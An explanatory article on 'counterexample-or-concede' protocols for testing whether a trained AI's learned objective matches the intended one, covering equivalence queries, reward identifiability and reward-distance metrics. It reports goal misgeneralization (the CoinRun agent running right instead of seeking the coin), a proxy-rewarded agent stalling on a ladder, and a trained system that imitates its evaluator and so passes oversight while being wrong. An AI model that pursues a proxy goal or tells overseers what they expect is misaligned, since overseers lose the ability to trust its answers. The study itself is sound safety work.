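# Counterexample-or-concede protocols: testing whether a learned objective matches the intended one

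## How the protocol works

A counterexample-or-concede protocol tests whether a trained system pursues the objective its makers intended. An overseer, which may be a person, a group or a program, looks for a counterexample, or distinguishing input, on which the system's objective and the intended one give different answers. If the overseer finds one, the system fails. If the search ends without one, the overseer concedes, accepting the system's objective as equivalent to the intended one. "Counterexample-or-concede" is not an established term. It describes a family of procedures from learning theory, reinforcement learning and the testing of AI models, most of which go by other names. All of them raise the question of whether a finite number of queries can ever justify conceding.

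The protocol compares two objectives. The intended objective is what the overseer wants the system to pursue, treated as a function that scores or classifies inputs, outcomes or behaviour. The learned objective is what the trained system actually pursues, as far as such a function can describe it. Nobody writes the learned objective down; it results from training, which adjusts a model until it does well on a finite set of examples. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that far more functions fit a finite sample than are correct beyond it. A system can therefore learn the wrong objective even when its developers specified the right one. The developers may also have specified the wrong one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, locate the alignment problem in the gap between what developers really want and the proxy that training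 optimises. A counterexample can expose either fault, provided the overseer judges the system's answers against the intended objective rather than the proxy.

### The steps

1. A developer or a learning algorithm proposes a system.
2. The overseer queries it within a budget, which may be a number of inputs, hours of work or an amount of computing. In each query the overseer gives the system an input, observes the answer and compares it with the intended one.
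3. If the two answers differ, the overseer rejects the system or sends it back for retraining, often with the counterexample added to the training data. The cycle then starts again.
4. If the budget runs out first, the overseer concedes.

The classic exact version is the equivalence query, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined for a learner trying to identify an unknown set. The learner proposes a set, and a teacher replies "yes" if it is exactly right or otherwise returns an element that belongs to only one of the two sets. In Angluin's poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher can refute this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the description but loses, or with a queen-high hand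 against a jack-high hand, where the first hand wins without fitting it.

Angluin's teacher always replies correctly, so a "yes" guarantees that the learner has succeeded. An overseer of a trained neural network can't guarantee this. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) restates the model to better fit deployed systems, such as a language model that its developer revises when users flag bad responses. In this version, the environment must accept a hypothesis that is exactly right, but it may also accept an inexact one as sufficient. One kind of environment in the paper goes through a sequence of inputs in order, returns the first on which the hypothesis and target disagree, and accepts if there is none. A fixed test suite works this way, so it passes a wrong hypothesis that differs from the target only on inputs outside the suite.

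### An example with three features

Suppose every input has three yes/no features, A, B and C, so that (1,0,0) is an input with only feature A. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. An objective labels each of them yes or no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible objectives. The overseer wants the system to answer yes exactly when feature A is present.

How much the overseer must check depends on which of the 256 the system could have learned. That set of candidates is the hypothesis class. Let it have only three members: "feature A", "feature B" and "feature C". The overseer tries (1,0,0). A system that learned "feature B" or "feature C" answers no, which is a counterexample, and the overseer rejects it without needing to know which of the two it learned. A system that answers yes can only have learned "feature A". The input (1,0,0) with the label yes is therefore a certificate, a set of labelled inputs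 that rules out every member of the hypothesis class except those identical to the target. (Other classes can need much larger ones.)

The candidates that agree with every answer so far make up the version space. In the textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell defines it, for a hypothesis class H, a target c and a set D of labelled examples, as the set of all h in H such that h(x) = c(x) for every example (x, c(x)) in D. When an overseer examines a finished system, the unknown c is the learned objective and the system's answers are the labels. The table shows the version space after one query that the system answered as the overseer intended.

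| Input (A, B, C) | Intended answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | no | A, B, C |
| (0,0,1) | no | A, B |
| (0,1,0) | no | A, C |
| (0,1,1) | no | A |
| (1,0,0) | yes | A |
| (1,0,1) | yes | A, C |
| (1,1,0) | yes | A, B |
| (1,1,1) | yes | A, B, C |

Of the eight inputs, two are each enough to show whether the learned objective matches the intended one, and four each rule out only one rival. All three candidates give the same answer on the other two, (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), so an overseer who spent the whole budget on those would see only correct answers and learn nothing about which candidate the model had learned.

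If the hypothesis class contains all 256 objectives, each correct answer halves the version space, to 128, then 64, and so on. After seven correct answers, the two remaining candidates are "feature A" and an objective that differs from it only on the one unchecked input. The second is a deceiver, a hypothesis that agrees with the target everywhere except on a small set of inputs. Only the eighth query eliminates it, so the overseer has to check all eight inputs.

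The same thing happens in Mitchell's larger example, where six attributes describe a day's weather. They give 96 possible days and 2⁹⁶ ways to sort those days into yes and no, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A learner that allows all of these must see all 96 days, because exactly half of the remaining candidates classify any unseen day as yes and half as no. Mitchell also considers a learner that allows only conjunctions of attribute values, such as "sunny and warm". This learner has 973 candidates and can generalise from a few examples, but it cannot represent "sunny or cloudy" and goes wrong if the truth has that form.

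An overseer who narrows the class takes the same risk. With three candidates in mind, the overseer concedes after one correct answer on (1,0,0). But suppose the system had learned "feature A, or B and C together", which is not one of the three. It would also answer yes on (1,0,0), and the overseer would accept a system that gives the wrong answer on (0,1,1).

### Two objectives that coincide in training

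A system's training can consist entirely of inputs like (1,1,1), on which the rivals all agree. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game where the character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level.

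"Reach the coin" and "go right" had coincided on every training level, so good performance on those levels did not show which goal the agent had learned. An overseer who drew new test levels from the same source would have conceded, but a level with the coin somewhere else provides the counterexample.

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it can happen when the specification is correct, as it was here, since only the coin ever earned a reward. It also differs from incompetence. Nobody could attribute a rival objective to an agent that failed because it got stuck or moved at random.

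Moving the coin showed that the agent had not learned "reach the coin", but not what it had learned instead. To test two alternatives, "move right" and "move to the wall at the end of the level", Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right". They also found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. This is encouraging for the retraining step, though the experimenters knew in advance which two objectives they needed to separate.

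### What an empty search supports

One input on which the two objectives disagree is enough to prove that they differ, but to be the same they must agree on every input. In the three-feature example, seven correct answers out of eight do not prove that the objectives are the same, because the deceiver would have given the same seven.

Additional assumptions can let the overseer prove equivalence. If the overseer knows that the system learned one of the three single-feature objectives, the correct answer on (1,0,0) proves equivalence, and conceding records that proof. Mitchell calls such assumptions an inductive bias, meaning what must be added to the data for a conclusion about unseen cases to follow deductively. If the added assumption is a guess, the overseer concedes without proof because it has decided to stop looking for counterexamples.

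According to Angluin, a learner without a teacher who can answer equivalence queries may draw random labelled examples instead. If none conflicts with its hypothesis, the learner continues "as though the equivalence query had returned the answer yes". In place of the teacher's answer, it gets a statistical limit on how often the hypothesis is likely to be wrong on inputs drawn in the same way.

How much a concession is worth depends on four things: a standard of sameness, a limited hypothesis class, a competent search and trustworthy answers.

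The standard of sameness determines which differences between objectives count. With three features, it was easy to require the same label on all eight inputs. For a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes, requiring identical scores would be too strict, since doubling every reward changes all the scores but none of the decisions. Langosco and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Amin and Singh, distinguish this harmless ambiguity from the kind in which two reward functions would call for different behaviour in some situation that has not yet come up. A standard that covered only the original CoinRun levels would be too loose, because it would treat "reach the coin" and "go right" as the same objective.

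A neural network's hypothesis class is enormous. Maier and colleagues define it as the set of all functions that the architecture can represent under some setting of its weights, which is much more like the 256 candidates than the three. An overseer who wants a shorter list needs evidence about what training tends to produce. Brown and Young (2026) offer some evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and then recorded which object each agent chose in 276 pairings, nearly all of them new to the agent. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and a preference learned in the first stage survived training on a different goal in the second. If similar regularities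 held in large models, an overseer could rule out many candidates before asking any questions. However, the mazes are deliberately simple, and a tendency that holds in about 90% of cases does not rule out a deceiver.

A search is competent if it would find a distinguishing input whenever one exists. This is easy with eight inputs but may take great skill with game levels or pages of text. Sampling more of what the system saw in training would never have turned up the moved coin. It helps to look where the system does worst. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for high average reward with training that minimises regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, in the worst environment. In theory, goal misgeneralization can survive when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret.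 In the grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

A refutation depends on trustworthy answers, even though it needs neither a limited hypothesis class nor a thorough search. If the overseer wrongly believes that the intended answer on (1,0,0) is no, a system that learned exactly the right objective will appear to have failed. Mitchell notes a similar problem for a learner, where a single false label is certain to remove the correct target from the version space.

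In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who trains a system to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" agree on every training example. They differ only after training, on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not distinguish between agents that are equally capable in training, and the evaluator makes mistakes anywhere outside the training conditions, the method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. Suppose the same engineer now acts as overseer and tests both kinds of system on the subtle bugs. The engineer would mistake the honest system's disagreement for a counterexample and reject that system, but would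 concede when testing the imitator, because it always agrees with the engineer.

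## What it means for two objectives to match

In the three-feature example, two objectives matched if they gave the same label to all eight inputs. Reinforcement learning describes objectives with reward functions, and requiring two reward functions to give identical scores is too strict. So an overseer has to decide which differences count as mismatches before searching for counterexamples.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, an environment with a set of states, a set of actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, sometimes at random. Its value is the average total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.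 An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy.

### Five standards

From strictest to loosest, an overseer could require:

1. **Identical rewards.** Both functions give the same number for every transition.
2. **Identical rewards up to scaling and shaping.** Multiplying one function by a positive constant and adding a "potential shaping" term, explained below, produces the other.
3. **The same ordering of policies.** Whenever one function ranks a policy above another, so does the other function.
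4. **The same optimal policies.** The functions agree on which policies are best, but perhaps not on the rest.
5. **A value loss of at most ε.** A policy π that is optimal for the learned reward gives up at most ε of intended value, whichever state it starts from. In symbols, V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s, where V\* is the best achievable value under the intended reward and V^π is the value of π.

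In a fixed environment, a pair of objectives that meets one standard also meets all the looser ones. An example with a robot at a junction shows that the standards differ. The robot can go to room A, go to room B or take a lift that stops at floor C or floor D with equal probability. It collects a reward on arrival, and the episode ends. The intended rewards are 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C and D.

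| Learned reward at A, B, C, D | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0, 0 | Identical rewards |
| 23, 21, 3, 3 | Scaling and shaping (double, then add 3) |
| 10, 9, 20, −20 | Same ordering of policies |
| 10, 0, 9, 9 | Same optimal policies |
| 9, 10, 0, 0 | Value loss of at most 1 |
| 0, 9, 10, 10 | None, unless ε is 10 or more |

The learned reward at floor C is 20, but the overseer intended 0. This mismatch is a counterexample under the two strictest standards. It is harmless in this building because the lift is still worth 0 on average and every policy keeps its intended value. But if someone repairs the lift so that it always stops at C, the robot will prefer the lift to room A and collect an intended reward of 0.

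The reward 10, 0, 9, 9 is modelled on an example that *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses to argue against judging a reward by the behaviour it produces. With this reward, the robot correctly goes to A, but if A closes, it takes the lift, the option its users like least. With the reward 9, 10, 0, 0, the robot goes to the wrong room even while A is open, but an overseer who tolerates a loss of 1 can still concede.

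*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the ordering of policies in a fixed environment: positive scaling, potential shaping, and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that leaves the action's average reward unchanged. The 20 and −20 at C and D are a redistribution of this kind.

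### Why potential shaping cancels

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. It then adds to every transition the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer path, so after n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts the value of every policy equally.

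Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is 5 at a halfway point and 0 elsewhere. An agent that reaches the halfway point in one step gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. When it moves on, it loses 5, which the discount reduces to 4.5. Staying there forever also cancels the gain, because each further step loses 0.5 and those losses add up to 4.5 after discounting.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. They also showed the converse, which Gleave and colleagues restate: any other addition to the reward will replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones for some combination of reward function and transition probabilities.

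A proxy reward can lead to very bad behavior if it adds a bonus that is never subtracted later. In an example from Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that it can rarely leave. To reach a goal with a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. The proxy matches the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it gives M/20. If M is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough, the best policy for the proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever. Its true average reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. Van Roy attributes a real failure to the same mistake of treating a means as an end. An agent that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human comparisons climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stalled on the top rung.

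So an overseer cannot tell from the size of a numerical discrepancy whether it matters.

### What different kinds of data leave open

An overseer can rarely read a reward function directly off a trained system and usually has to infer it from actions or answers to questions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts. It treats a data source as a function f of the reward function. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and the reward is only "partially identifiable".

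In the table, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A noisy judge prefers the better of two trajectories more reliably when their total rewards are further apart.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy, which takes better actions more often | Shaping and redistribution |
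| The total reward of each complete trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states; changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, more |

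Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal more than error-free ones. If a judge prefers one fragment 95% of the time and another only 55% of the time, those rates show how large the gaps are, while a judge who never errs reveals only the order. Order alone may not be enough, because someone who ranks room A above B and B above C might value them at 10, 9 and 0 or at 10, 2 and 0. B is better than an even chance of A or C under the first set of values but worse under the second. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the judge's errors follow the assumed formula exactly, and real people's errors are unlikely to.

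Ambiguity about the reward function does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data have the same optimal policies and the overseer needs only an optimal policy. In a fixed environment, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are good enough for finding an optimal policy, but error-free comparisons are the notable exception.

The guarantee does not carry over to a new environment. They also prove that if a data source can't detect redistribution, the average learned reward of an action can take any value wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old. The repaired lift is a small example of this. The result requires rewards to depend on the state an action leads to, as they do at floors C and D.

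*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results from finite to continuous sets of states and actions. If the expert's policy includes some randomness, the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and changes in places the expert never goes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why. If two reward functions produce the same policy and the same trajectories, the expert's data has the same distribution under both, so no estimation method can separate them.

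Other researchers do not require the learner to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) requires only that the learned reward lead a player to respond to others in approximately the same way as the true reward would. Learning even such a reward can be impossible when the learner observes a single fixed pair of policies.

Varying the environment helps more than collecting more data from the same one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments, with linearly independent transition probabilities, guarantee transfer even when the reward remains partly unidentified. An overseer can vary the environment if they are able to rebuild it, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin, but not if they can only watch recordings.

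### Measuring the distance between rewards

Even when the overseer can compute both reward functions, subtracting one from the other is a poor test of whether they match. Multiplying a reward function by a million produces a large difference from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values differs very little from its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

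Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward function with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential that shaping adds to the first term cancels against the averages. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for exact opposites.

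A small EPIC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. For an intended reward R and a learned reward R̂, the value lost is at most

16K‖R‖₂ · EPIC(R, R̂) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward function and K is large if the optimal policies often use transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound can cover environments that nobody has tested, but it can also be very loose. At γ = 0.99, 16/(1 − γ) is already 1,600.

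EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it gives a positive distance between the intended reward and 10, 9, 20, −20 even in the building where the difference is harmless. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces metrics that use these probabilities. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric removes shaping and redistribution from each reward function, divides each result by its size to remove scaling, and measures the distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

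They also prove upper and lower bounds on the loss from switching policies. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the intended value by at most U × (highest intended value − lowest intended value) × distance, where U is a constant for the environment and the metric. The worst such loss has a matching lower bound, so if the distance is large, some switch that meets this condition would greatly lower the intended value. An overseer with a tolerance ε could use the upper bound to decide whether to concede, although the bound limits the average loss over starting states rather than the loss from each one.

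In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Larger environments require estimating distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for a negated reward was 1.7, so the estimates still put the alternatives in a sensible order. But an overseer who insisted on a distance near zero would have rejected an equivalent objective.

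Both methods require the intended reward function, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest building a stand-in from a large set of human judgements. For this to help, someone must establish that the stand-in is within some distance δ of the intended reward. A learned reward is then at most δ farther from the intended reward than from the stand-in.

A suitable reward function may not exist. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but is wrong about which one leads there. Any reward that makes the robot press the correct switch looks wrong to the supervisor, and any reward the supervisor approves sends the robot to the unsafe state. They propose comparing the robot's behaviour with the outcomes the person expects, such as reaching one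 state and avoiding another. By that standard, a reward function is misspecified if any of its optimal policies violates an expectation.

### Behaviour and motive

The identifiability results assume a known link between reward and behaviour, for example that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Someone who knows the person's entire policy π can look for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

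There are far too many. Every reward function fits, because a planner could output π whatever reward it receives. Among the pairs that always work are:

- a planner that ignores its input and outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function.

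Any sensible pair (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who calls when she could have folded. Her call is consistent with two opposite motives. She may want to win the money and think, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he will.

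Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Applying p to R produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs in the list add only a few lines of code to π, which puts them among the simplest available. Informal arguments support the conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex, because it needs more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or for wine, and how much of that effect counts as a mistake. The result about doubles is firmer. In any reasonable programming language, (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), so simplicity can't determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

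One could object that the same reasoning would undermine physics. The history of the universe can also be split into laws and starting conditions, and a "law" that outputs the whole history from any starting conditions would be about as short as the program that generates the history. Yet physicists succeed in finding simple laws, perhaps because they too rely on more than simplicity. In any case, a strange split is harmless if someone only wants to predict behaviour, but becomes dangerous when someone separates the reward from its planner and optimises it.

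Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation, but people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases of simulated agents, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either it is close to optimal or its rewards are known on some tasks. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used to approximate the planner was so inexact that its errors outweighed this benefit.

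A bias can even help an observer infer someone's preferences, if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the observer can't tell from their route which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward.

The argument also applies to an overseer who infers a trained system's objective from its behaviour, because the mathematics doesn't require π to be a human policy. The overseer may have evidence that an observer of people lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Alice's motive would be plain if she were a program anyone could read, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. Reading the program reveals her motive only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a neural network's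 internal variables have no names. The developer also knows which reward the training used, but the CoinRun agent shows that a system can learn a different one.

### Motives that never affect behaviour

Suppose two combinations of reward and planner choose the same action in every state of every environment the system could meet, including those where nobody is watching. Then no behavioural query can distinguish them, and an overseer who cares only about what the system does loses nothing by conceding that the two match.

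Most motives are less completely hidden than that. Alice's motive does not affect this hand, but it would affect one in which she knew Bob's cards. The learned reward of 20 at floor C does not affect the robot's choices while the lift stops at random, but it does as soon as the stops are no longer random. In such cases, the overseer has not yet created the conditions in which the two objectives lead to different choices.

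A motive that has no effect on the present system can matter if someone changes the planner. An agent may want the opposite of what its users want but behave perfectly because it reliably fails to get it. If a developer then improves its planning, or passes its reward function to a more capable system, the resulting system may start to succeed. The overseer therefore has to decide in advance which environments and later uses a concession should cover. Rewards of 20 and −20 for floors C and D are acceptable if the robot will only ever work in the building with the random lift, but not if the developer plans to reuse the reward function elsewhere.

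## Learning from counterexamples

When an overseer returns a counterexample, the developer can retrain the system and propose it again. Learning theory gives bounds on how many rounds it takes to reach exactly the right objective. The number depends on which proposals the developer may make, how the overseer picks counterexamples, and whether the developer can also ask about inputs it chooses.

In Angluin's 1988 model, the learner knows a list of N hypotheses, one of which is the target. It can propose a hypothesis in an equivalence query or ask for the correct label of a single input in a membership query. The teacher may answer a wrong proposal with any counterexample, including the least informative one, so a learning method must work whichever one the teacher picks.

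### Majority vote

Suppose first that the learner may propose any rule at all, even one that is not on the list. A good choice is the majority vote of the version space, which answers yes to an input exactly when more than half of the remaining candidates do. If the teacher replies with a counterexample x, there are two cases:

- The proposal answered yes to x, so the correct label is no. More than half of the candidates answered yes, and the learner discards them all.
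- The proposal answered no to x, so the correct label is yes. At least half of the candidates answered no, and the learner discards those.

Each counterexample eliminates at least half of the version space. After k counterexamples, at most N/2ᵏ of the original N candidates remain, so log₂ N counterexamples are enough to leave only the target.

With the three candidates "feature A", "feature B" and "feature C", the majority vote is "at least two features are present". If the target is "feature A", this proposal is wrong on only two inputs, (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). Either one rules out both other candidates, so a single counterexample identifies the target even if the teacher is unhelpful.

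If all 256 objectives are possible, half of them answer yes to any given input, so the learner starts by proposing "always no". The teacher must return an input that has feature A. After four counterexamples, the proposal answers yes to exactly the four inputs with feature A, and the teacher accepts it. Sixteen candidates still fit all the counterexamples, and the teacher's acceptance rules out the 15 that weren't proposed. An overseer who could only check inputs one at a time would have to check all eight inputs.

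A learner usually can't store the whole version space, but it can sometimes compute the majority vote without storing it. Angluin's example includes rules that accept an input only if it meets every condition on a list, where each condition says that one of n features is present or absent. The learner starts with all 2n possible conditions, which contradict one another, so its first proposal rejects everything. Each counterexample is an input that the current proposal wrongly rejects, and the learner deletes the conditions that this input violates. Each counterexample removes at least one condition, so 2n counterexamples are enough.

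If the teacher only replied "no" without showing a counterexample, the learner could need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, even if it could also make membership queries. For 20 features, that is 1,048,575 queries, compared with at most 40 counterexamples when the teacher shows them. Similarly, an overseer who tells a developer only that a system failed leaves out most of the useful information.

### Proposals confined to the class

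Majority vote works less well when the learner may propose only hypotheses from the list. Suppose the target is a secret string of n bits, and each of the 2ⁿ hypotheses has the form "yes to this string, no to all others". When the learner proposes a string, the teacher can return that string as the counterexample, labeled no, which eliminates only that hypothesis. Membership queries do no better, because the teacher can keep answering no. The learner may therefore need 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

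Letting the learner also propose the empty set removes the difficulty. The empty set contains no strings, so the only possible counterexample is the secret string itself. The empty set is also the majority vote of the hypotheses, since each string belongs to only one of them.

In *Bounds in Query Learning*, Chase and Freitag (2019) give a general account of what goes wrong. They look for rules that match some member of the class on any small set of inputs but that the learner may not propose. "Always no" is such a rule because, on any set of inputs that omits at least one string, it gives the same labels as the hypothesis for an omitted string. A teacher can therefore answer every proposal as if "always no" were the target, and the learner will not detect this until it has gone through nearly all the strings.

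Braverman and colleagues give several reasons for limiting a developer's proposals to the class. Developers usually update a model by changing its parameters within a fixed architecture, so they can only propose what that architecture can represent. A majority vote may also fail to be a valid answer. Suppose three candidate rankings remain: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority vote is circular and therefore not a ranking.

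### Approximate fingerprints

The single-string class is artificial, but in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990), Angluin found a looser version of the same problem in several important classes. Let T be a set of possible targets. An input w and a label b form an α-approximate fingerprint if fewer than a fraction α of the targets in T give w the label b.

A teacher can use fingerprints to return unhelpful counterexamples. Suppose that for every proposal there is an input on which fewer than one in a million targets agree with the proposal. The teacher returns that input as a counterexample, which eliminates only the few targets that agree with the proposal on it. After 500,000 such counterexamples, more than half of the targets are still possible.

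Let n measure the size of the problem. A class has the approximate fingerprint property if, for every polynomial q, this can happen for fractions smaller than 1/q(n) when proposals have length at most q(n). No polynomial number of equivalence queries is then enough, however much computing power the learner has. Angluin proved that the property holds for finite automata (machines that read a string one symbol at a time while moving between a fixed number of states), for context-free grammars, and for logical formulas written as an "or" of "ands". Any reasonably short formula of this last kind either accepts some input with few features present or rejects some input with few features absent. Angluin constructs a set of targets, nearly all of which classify that input the opposite way.

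Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, proved the converse, that any class without approximate fingerprints can be learned with polynomially many equivalence queries, though finding the right proposals may take an impractical amount of computation. Gavaldà also showed that Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates, would be efficiently learnable from equivalence queries if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. Counterexamples therefore provide enough information to learn circuits, and the obstacle is computation.

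Membership queries can make up for unhelpful counterexamples, and a learner that uses both can identify a finite automaton in polynomial time. Schapire and Tsang (2003) explain in the lecture notes *COS 511* that two strings lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces different answers. The learner keeps a collection of endings, uses membership queries to sort strings into states, and proposes the resulting machine. If that machine wrongly merges two states, a counterexample supplies a new ending that separates them.

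Membership queries alone are not enough to learn every automaton efficiently. An automaton can accept only one sequence of n characters, like a combination lock. With two possible characters, distinguishing it from one that rejects every sequence can take about 2ⁿ queries.

### Random counterexamples

These worst cases require a teacher who deliberately picks uninformative counterexamples. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) instead had the teacher draw each counterexample at random from a known distribution, restricted to the inputs where the proposal is wrong. They proved that a learner who proposes only hypotheses from the class can then identify any target in an expected number of equivalence queries of at most log₂ N.

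In the single-string example, a wrong proposal and the target disagree on exactly two strings, the proposed one and the secret one. If both are equally likely to come up, each counterexample has an even chance of revealing the secret, so the learner needs two counterexamples on average.

*Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018) gives an easier method with a short proof. The learner proposes the member of the version space that is most likely to match the majority vote on an input drawn at random from the input distribution. Call this proposal h and the target c, and suppose there are only two labels.

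1. Where h and c agree, they match the majority vote equally often.
2. Where they disagree, exactly one of them matches it.
3. Overall, h matches the majority vote at least as often as c does. So h must match it on at least half of the inputs where the two disagree, again weighted by likelihood.
4. A random counterexample comes from those inputs. With probability at least ½, the target is therefore in the minority there, and the learner can discard at least half of the version space.

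On average, each counterexample removes at least a quarter of the remaining candidates, so a learner starting with N candidates needs at most log₄⁄₃ N counterexamples in expectation, or about 2.4 log₂ N. For a secret 20-bit string, this bound is about 48, and Angluin and Dohrn's more complicated method lowers it to 20. With an adversarial teacher, the worst case was 1,048,575 counterexamples.

Real overseers tend to report the simplest failure or the first one they find, rather than a random one. Braverman and colleagues show that this can be just as good as random reporting. Their result covers any "symmetric" teacher, meaning one who would return the same counterexample if the proposal and the target swapped places. A teacher who goes through a fixed list and reports the first disagreement is symmetric. The unhelpful teacher in the single-string example is not, because that teacher always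 returns the string the learner proposed.

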